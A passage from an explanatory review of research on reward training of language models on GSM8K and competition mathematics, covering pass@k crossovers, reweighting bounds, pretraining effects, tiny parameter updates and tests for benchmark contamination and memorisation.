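Yue and colleagues also mention a smaller experiment by Dang and colleagues that used GSM8K. Pass@k dropped quickly when they trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and it did not recover. Training by imitation can have a similar effect. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes drawing 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The longer the model had imitated given solutions, the more it repeated a single line of reasoning, much as OpenAI's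 researchers had found in 2021.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Before training, a model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it might solve one 95% of the time and never solve the other.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | (0.95 + 0)/2 = 0.475 |
| pass@2 | 1 − 0.7^2 = 0.510 | (1 − 0.05^2 + 0)/2 = 0.499 |
| pass@10 | 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.972 | (1 − 0.05^10 + 0)/2 = 0.500 |

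After training, the model does much better with one attempt, slightly worse with two and far worse with ten. More attempts barely help it, because it already solves the first problem almost every time and can't solve the second.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found a real pair of this kind. A 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL, a version of the same model after prolonged reward training, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

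Yang also checked whether the published crossings could be due to chance. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same solutions, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead tested the whole curve at once, counting a crossing only if the trained model led at small k and fell behind at large k. The table gives the trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points. The SimpleRL models were tested on a mixed set of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the others on 1,060 competition problems.

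| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Curves cross at | Crossing supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5 7B | +14.5 | −2.5 | 25 | narrowly |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5 14B | +14.3 | −1.7 | 34 | no |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5 32B | +14.8 | −2.1 | 34 | no |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 22 | yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 25 | yes |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | none | no |
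| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 15 | no |

The SimpleRL models are the ones Yue and colleagues used. The fourth, based on Llama, crossed at k = 74 and also failed the test. The one that passed no longer did so after a correction for running many tests. A failed test is weak evidence against a crossing, because even 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a loss of two points. In controlled GRPO runs on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 3,000 new problems, all four trained versions fell behind the original model at about k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead throughout.

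The limit on solution length can also create or hide a crossing. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so a tight limit cuts off more of theirs. For DeepScaleR on one set of 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

Where the loss is real, it comes from a small minority of problems. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of those the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually failed even when Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution. So the training does seem to prevent the model from finding some solutions, but this effect is much smaller than the gain in accuracy at one attempt.

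### What the reweighting proof covers

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give the second view a mathematical basis. Starting from the reweighting formula derived earlier, they prove that the gain in solve rate can't exceed the starting rate multiplied by

e^(1/β) − 1

Their proof assumes a reward of 1 or 0, a KL penalty with a coefficient β above zero, and training that reaches the exact optimum for every problem. They also ran experiments on small models that they pretrained from scratch.

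The bound is looser when β is smaller. With β = 1, the gain is at most 1.7 times the starting rate, so a model that solves a problem one time in a thousand would still almost always fail. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the limit is about 70 billion times the starting rate, so a solve rate of one in a million could rise to nearly 100% without breaking the bound. GRPO's rescaled rewards make this comparison inexact. The proof does not cover runs without a KL penalty, such as DAPO or the Omni-MATH run above.

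Sampling is a tighter limit in practice, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues. With eight attempts per group, a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt appears about once in 125,000 groups.

The proofs by Ni and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues are compatible, because making sound solutions more frequent is a form of reweighting. They differ on the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning, which can be measured. In the earlier example this share is 0.27/0.41, or 66%, and under the formula it stays there however long the training lasts, because every correct solution gains by the same factor. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and found that the share rose steadily on both easy and hard training problems. This suggests that the model learned something across problems, which a problem-by-problem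 formula does not capture. The evidence is tentative, because a model judged the reasoning and the formula only approximates a run without a KL penalty.

### Lucky guesses on integer answers

Supporters of the first view object that pass@k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would solve about 12% of the problems at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. A model that can narrow the possibilities would do better. GSM8K answers are mostly small whole numbers, so the same objection could apply there.

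Guessing seems to matter little on GSM8K, however. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Excluding the problems with no sound solution would change either model's pass@128 by less than 0.2 points. In a similar check of AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that guessing is a bigger concern on AIME, where Wen and colleagues also found many flawed solutions with correct answers.

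Their stricter score requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may reject a base model's terse but valid solutions more often than a trained model's fuller ones. A judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning will also make more such mistakes as K grows.

Programming problems largely avoid the problem of guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. But results on code also conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up there as well, while *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reward training kept a lead of about 10 points on a set of programming problems from k = 8 to k = 64. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, while a lead of 5 points remained on code. The paper suggests that the AIME lead shrank because the range of possible answers is small,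 although both models may have been running out of new problems they could solve. Guessing can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement between these studies, because their models and training data also differ.

### Whether reliability counts as learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reward training. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% for one attempt and 78% within eight attempts.

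On the second view, the model learned nothing new about those problems. But we would ordinarily say that a pupil who went from solving one such problem in four to solving nearly all of them had learned something. The higher success rate also matters in practice, because a new problem has no answer key for picking out the base model's occasional correct answers.

What a model "can already do" also depends on the number of attempts, k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They reasonably chose values of k that are practical for researchers to run, but this makes the boundary of a model's ability depend partly on the computing budget.

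A rise in pass@k does not prove new reasoning either. If training only makes a model repeat a solution it already had more often, raising a problem's solve rate from 0.01% to 0.5%, the problem's expected contribution to pass@1024 rises from 0.10 to 0.99. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved in a fixed number of attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the most common result was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

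Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 solutions had used. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 solutions are too few to tell, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among them.

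### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond its base model's limits. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the results of ProRL, a well-known attempt to do this, show that reasoning scores can keep improving over thousands of training steps. Yang's test nevertheless found a supported crossing for ProRL, with the first loss somewhere between k = 12 and k = 63. Prolonged training greatly improved ProRL's results on single attempts but did not remove the loss at large k.

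Two other studies from 2026 tracked coverage during training. *Ring-Zero* describes reward training on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* calls the early phase a real expansion of the model's reasoning, but also says that the new patterns had been "dormant" since pretraining, which is close to the second view.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reward training. The model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training continued, so the total number solved fell and hid the gain. The base model may still have had a small chance of solving the problems it failed, since a problem with a solve rate of 0.3% would go unsolved in 256 attempts 46% of the time.

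Du and colleagues found that a short run mostly taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to present answers in the required format. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy, scored without regard to format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Together, these results are evidence that the base model's pass@k is not a fixed ceiling. They also give little reason to expect that longer training alone will keep widening the range of problems a model can solve.

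### Where the two views make different predictions

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "learning", and no experiment will settle that. The two views also disagree about three matters of fact:

- **The role of the starting model.** If the reward only brings out existing answers, the same training should help some models a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on what they learned earlier.
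- **Performance on unseen problems.** If the training teaches sound reasoning, higher scores should hold up on fresh problems that the model can't have met before.
- **Transfer.** If that reasoning is general, practice on grade-school arithmetic should also help with harder mathematics and with tasks outside mathematics.

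## How far the starting model decides the result

The starting model's effect on the result is hard to test with most published models because their makers rarely disclose the pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on known data and then training them on GSM8K with reinforcement learning.

### Solution formats as a trace of the pretraining data

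The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Their pretraining data combined general mathematical documents with up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

- **TinyGSM**, the 12.3 million synthetic problems described earlier. Every solution is a Python function with the same name, and it begins by copying out the question.
- **OpenMathInstruct1**, with 1.8 million solutions. These also contain code, but between special tags.
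- **OpenMathInstruct2**, with 14 million solutions in ordinary English.

A program can search a model's solutions for these marks and work out which collection each solution resembles. The method is approximate because it counts any solution without recognisable code as ordinary English. All three collections were also derived from GSM8K's training problems, so the models had already been trained on problems closely resembling those used for the reward training.

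Zhao and colleagues applied PPO straight after pretraining and rewarded only correct answers. A small model pretrained on all three datasets at first answered in a mix of their formats. Within the first epoch of PPO it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, and its pass@1 rose fastest during the same period.

They also measured majority-vote accuracy, where the model answers each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. This rose by about 5 points, while pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. The model had become more accurate on a single attempt and its answers less varied, as the second view predicts.

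A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety. When Zhao and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept writing some solutions in ordinary English. Its pass@1 ended up about the same, and its pass@64 did not fall. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as β = 0.001. With GRPO, however, TinyGSM-style solutions became dominant even at the higher β, perhaps because the software applied the penalty differently.

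Switching to a better format explains only part of the improvement. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved, although it had learned no other format. Its style also became more uniform in ways that can't affect the answer, such as using one kind of quotation mark. The billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, a harder test they had not trained on.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of passes over TinyGSM in the small model's pretraining, from one to eight. More passes led to a higher score after reward training and a larger gain from it. More passes also raised pass@64, but reward training did not. In this experiment, pretraining widened the range of problems the model could solve, and reward training made it solve them more reliably.

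### When the less accurate format wins

The earlier formula for sound and unsound reasoning also applies to two solution formats. On a given problem, GRPO on average favours whichever format succeeds more often, so the more accurate format should usually become dominant. This happened in most of the small-model runs, even when the more accurate format started out less common. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but reward training soon moved it to the more accurate TinyGSM format.

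Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar mixture of formats, and the TinyGSM format was again more accurate, but during training the model's outputs shifted to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The model finished less accurate than the previous one, and its score fell further late in the run. With GRPO, a model with the same pretraining collapsed and did not recover.

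The researchers call this a failure of the training but do not explain it. The formula describes the average effect of training on one problem at a time, but a real update changes parameters that all problems share. Heavy repetition in pretraining may also have made one format easier to reinforce, regardless of its accuracy.

Model size also affected the result. A billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched to answering in ordinary English, although English was its rarest format and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM. It still finished with a higher score than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could reason correctly in English, while the small one depended on simpler code. A format's accuracy before training is therefore an imperfect guide to which format the model will end up using, because accuracy within a format can also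 improve.

### Training only 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) restricted how much the training could change the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, with GRPO on GSM8K, but used only a handful of trainable parameters.

Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

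W′ = W + AB

Even at its smallest setting, this trains about three million numbers in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, uses a more restricted update:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks a matrix into simple components ordered by strength. The main experiments keep only the two strongest components. Each P is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers, and training adjusts only the v's.

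The update uses Vᵀ to reduce the matrix's input to two numbers, the bracketed sum to mix them, and UΣ to turn the mixture into a change in the output. If a matrix has only one v, training can choose only the size and sign of a change whose pattern was fixed in advance. A model has hundreds of these matrices, but they can share the same v's, so the total number of v's can be as low as one.

Each run lasted three epochs, with four solutions per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

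| Numbers trained | Reward training (GRPO) | Imitation (SFT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The 76% figure is in doubt because another table in the paper lists the same model at 88.2% before training. Reinforcement learning raised the score by about 4 points when it adjusted only one parameter. Training by imitation worked well only when it could adjust at least a million parameters.

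### Few bits, but relevant ones

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each method supplies. Imitation raises the probability of every token in a given solution, including names, phrasing and the order of remarks. The data doesn't indicate which of these matter for getting the answer right, so a small update has to spread its capacity over all of them.

In reward training, the model writes the solutions itself, and they contain no useful information about the task until the program scores them. Each score is yes or no, so k solutions provide at most k bits. Features that help produce correct answers turn up more often in rewarded solutions, and their effect accumulates over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

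This makes it plausible that a small update could be enough, but it doesn't explain why 13 numbers are enough. With 7,473 problems, four solutions each and three epochs, the program gave about 90,000 rewards. Those rewards carry at most 11 kilobytes of information, while the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes.

The comparison with imitation also has a weakness, because the model did not write the solutions it imitated and so had to adopt an unfamiliar style as well as learn to solve the problems. Carrino and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, show that imitating given solutions can lower an instruction-tuned model's score. A fairer test would train the same 13 numbers by having the model imitate its own correct solutions. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that imitation might behave differently in that case.

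### What 26 bytes can hold

The 26-byte update holds 208 bits. Storing one bit about each GSM8K training problem would take 934 bytes, so the update can't contain the answers to the training set. It also has no room for a multiplication table or a written-out method for solving word problems. Almost all the knowledge the model uses must come from its fixed parameters.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. In their runs on harder mathematics, larger updates tended to produce longer responses and higher rewards.

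A tiny update could switch a model to a general procedure that it rarely used before, just as the 18-byte instruction "Work step by step." can change every line of a solution. The size of the update limits how much information the training added, but it can't be used to determine how often the model could already solve the problems. That requires measuring pass@k before training.

The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the starting model. Morris and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on harder problems and averaged their scores over six mathematics tests. With 196 trained parameters, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 achieved 87% of the gain from training all its parameters. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, achieved only 29%. Within one model family, larger models generally needed fewer trained parameters.

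Reward training also changes few of a model's token choices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting models with four versions of them trained by reward on mathematics. It used the starting models' solutions to MATH-500 problems and compared each model's most probable token at every position. The starting and trained models differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the starting model's top five.

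When the researchers replaced the starting model's tokens at those positions with the trained model's choices, they got exactly the trained model's score. They treat this as evidence that the few changed tokens cause the improvement, but the match is almost guaranteed, because using the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree amounts to copying its solution.

In another, more informative experiment, they trained a LoRA adapter on only 100 problems to reproduce the trained model's token probabilities. The adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, yet it matched the trained model's accuracy on both MATH-500 and GSM8K.

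Akgül and colleagues conclude that reward training selects among options the model already has. This is true of individual tokens, but the whole solution may still be new. Replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign changes one token and can turn a wrong plan into a right one, even if both signs were likely before training.

### Choosing a method to suit the problem

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, built a task to observe selection. The problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results that wrap round after 10 and a new label for each number. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

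The researchers first trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate solutions to problems with two to five steps. They used only forward solutions for one version, only backward solutions for another, and a random mixture for the third. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps.

| Methods in the imitated solutions | Accuracy on short problems after imitation | Accuracy on long problems after reward training |
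|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

Before reward training, the third version picked a method at random. The training led it to work forwards on one kind of problem and backwards on the other. The versions that could use only one method still did poorly on the kind of problem that method didn't suit, and none of the models developed a new method.

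This result fits both views. The model only chose between methods it had already learned, but the solutions it had imitated didn't contain the rule for choosing. It learned that general and useful rule from the reward.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that even when 90% of the problems suited the forward method, the model kept the backward method for the rest. This also differs from Zhao and colleagues' models, in which one format took over. GSM8K problems may be so alike that a single format works best on nearly all of them, leaving no reason to keep a second.

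### Qwen and Llama

The same training recipe often helps Qwen models more than Llama models. In Carrino and colleagues' GRPO runs on GSM8K, two small Qwen models gained 9 to 10 points and a small Llama gained 5. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a three-billion-parameter Qwen reached 74% on GSM8K and a Llama of the same size reached 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved.

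The choice of base model can also affect how the writing changes during training. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes training two base models, Qwen and Llama, each with three billion parameters, with the same reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Qwen's correct solutions grew steadily longer. Llama typically began its answers with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores rose only slightly on some tests and fell on GSM8K.

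*Where and What to Reward* (2026) also reports smaller gains for Llama than for Qwen on tasks with checkable answers. Reward training on mathematics raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH-500 and from 20.6% to 25.4% on Minerva. The comparison is inexact because the Qwen run started from a base model and the Llama run from an instruction-tuned one.

Nobody has established the cause. Morris and colleagues mention several possible causes: differences in architecture, differences in pretraining, and Qwen having been trained on similar problems before. Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen, so the results may overstate how much the same training would improve other models.

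### What pretraining has to supply

Experiments on synthetic problems indicate more precisely what a model needs before reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

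In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with up to ten operations. Reward training never raised pass@128 on problems in that range, which the model could already solve. But reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. All the pretraining examples in that setting were simple two-operation problems. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reward training in that setting failed. At 1%, this basic exposure was enough for the model to learn to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

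Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether knowing the separate steps is enough. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Each test problem combines two to four operations. The table shows the percentage that Qwen3-1.7B solved in one attempt, before and after GRPO.

| Imitation training beforehand | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
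|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 | 0 |
| Each operation separately | 0 | 0 |
| Each separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| Each separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 98.8 |
| First only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 | 17.2 |

A model that performed both operations perfectly still learned nothing from the reward, because it never produced a complete solution that the program could reward. A hundred combined examples were enough to start the learning. The last row shows that producing complete solutions mattered more than mastering each part. The model in that row almost always failed at the second operation alone, but it sometimes used the operation correctly within a longer solution, and reward training built on those successes.

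A result in Qu's study also shows how easily tests can miss a rare ability. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned the operations separately failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. After GRPO, it solved 48% of them in one attempt. Before GRPO, the model could occasionally solve 6 of 2,000 training problems, and this seems to have been enough for the training to work.

For problems like those in GSM8K, a model can reach this point early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of a billion-parameter model and trained them with GRPO on questions modelled on GSM8K. For the checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve, and the researchers excluded them from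 the reported scores.

In these runs, pass@32 rose along with pass@1. When Bansal and colleagues first trained the model to imitate solutions to the same questions, later reward training lowered pass@32 slightly. They infer that the imitation, rather than the reward, causes the loss of variety. However, they measured only up to 32 attempts, and several of the crossings in Yang's tests came at about 32 attempts or later.

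On harder problems, the content of the pretraining data mattered more than model size. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical and reasoning text considerably increased the gain from reward training. Making the model four times larger raised its score before and after reward training but hardly changed the gain.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested a wider range of pretraining, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint of a billion-parameter model by imitation and then by reward on a mixture of GSM8K, MATH and harder problems. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reward training and reached higher final scores.

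In a parallel study of chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues examined which moves the training favoured. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

More preparation stops helping once the model solves most of the training problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports two runs on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. A model fresh from pretraining solved about 30% of its attempts at GSM8K early in the reinforcement learning, and its test score rose from 35.3% to 47.3% in 140 steps. A further-trained model solved about 77% of its attempts at MATH, and its test score barely changed, going from 55.7% to 55.2%. The two runs used different problems, but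 one would expect this contrast because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

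## Whether higher scores hold up on problems the model has not seen

If reward training teaches sound reasoning, the gains should also appear on new problems of the same kind. But a GSM8K score can rise without any improvement in reasoning, for several reasons:

- The model may have met the test problems, or close copies of them, in its earlier training data. Researchers call this contamination.
- The model may learn to write its answer in the form that the checking program expects.
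- The researchers may have measured the starting score in a way that made it too low.
- The answer key contains errors, so a model that has memorised the key gets credit for some wrong answers.

### Freshly written problems

The most direct way to check for memorization is to test a model on new problems that closely resemble GSM8K's. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes one such set, GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI commissioned. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones with a requested number of steps, without using language models. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched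 GSM8K's in size.

They then tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder for them. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems, than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

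A small gap for a single model is weak evidence, because a model whose true solve rate is 80% on both kinds of problem can easily score three points apart by chance on sets of this size. The repeated pattern within a model family is stronger evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, because models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its reward model, which learned to judge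 individual steps, passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions.

A gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores can also arise without leaked test problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other explanations that fit the results equally well: the two sets may be imperfectly matched, GSM1k may be harder in some way nobody measured, or a model may have adapted to GSM8K's conventions. The last matters most for reward training, because a model trained on GSM8K can legitimately learn those conventions.

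There are few results for newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K and 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k. The paper attributes the high GSM8K scores to "fragile memorization", but that explanation is too strong, because a drop of that size leaves most of the score intact. GSM1k is also becoming less useful as a check. Scale AI kept it private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, and web text used to train models after publication may include its problems.

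### Old problems with new numbers

Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the original problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on all of them. *GSM-Symbolic* also includes harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 25 models tested.

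| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Only the second column of scores tests for memory of particular problems, and most of the drops there are modest. The paper reports that every model's score fell, but its table shows o1-mini's score rising. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did.

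The third column measures something else, because the added clauses make the problems harder. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the solver must find the price of a 60-minute call. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Any solver with limited ability would probably be less accurate on the harder versions, whether or not it had seen the originals.

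The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is a real weakness in reading that GSM8K's clean questions don't reveal. Some of the altered questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether to count the donated items.

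Later work has somewhat weakened the claim about new numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between the 100 templates. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns.

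A test on 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points, so a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that a model's accuracy held steady. In the 2024 study, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than their average on the new versions. That count is also inconclusive, because all the models answered the same problems, and larger numbers in the new versions could have lowered all their scores together.

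Neither study compared a model before and after reward training. *From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino et al., 2025) did, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and less widely used programming languages. With one worked example in the prompt, standard GRPO training raised the share of GSM8K problems the model solved in Lisp within four attempts from 81% to 86%. But on the GSM-Symbolic problems with two added clauses, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 20.1% after 1,500 training steps. A reward that accounted for response length largely prevented the fall, so the cause may have been a change in how much the model wrote. The result comes from a single model on a coding task, but it shows that a GSM8K score can rise while performance on closely related problems falls sharply.

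### Rewards that ignore the answer

*Spurious Rewards* raised the question of memory again in 2025. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. The same rewards did little for Llama models. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from the model, the prompts or the training procedure.

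Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly and the percentage it went on to answer correctly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, question completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer correct | Llama 3.1 8B, question completed | Llama 3.1 8B, answer correct |
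|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A model is very unlikely to reproduce the missing 40% of a question word for word unless it has trained on the text. The sharp fall on tests published after Qwen2.5 supports the same conclusion. Llama's answer rates are less informative, because the base model solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full questions. Its instruction-tuned version solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a model that shows little evidence of memorisation can still sometimes reach the right answer from an incomplete question.

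Wu and colleagues did not include GSM8K in these tests. Their results make it plausible that Qwen2.5 was also trained on GSM8K problems, which are just as public, but don't measure how many it has memorized or how much memorization adds to its score.

The researchers next built a set of problems that no model could have seen. A program combined whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions. The answers often have many decimal places, and a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. The reward for an answer a, when the correct value is b, was therefore

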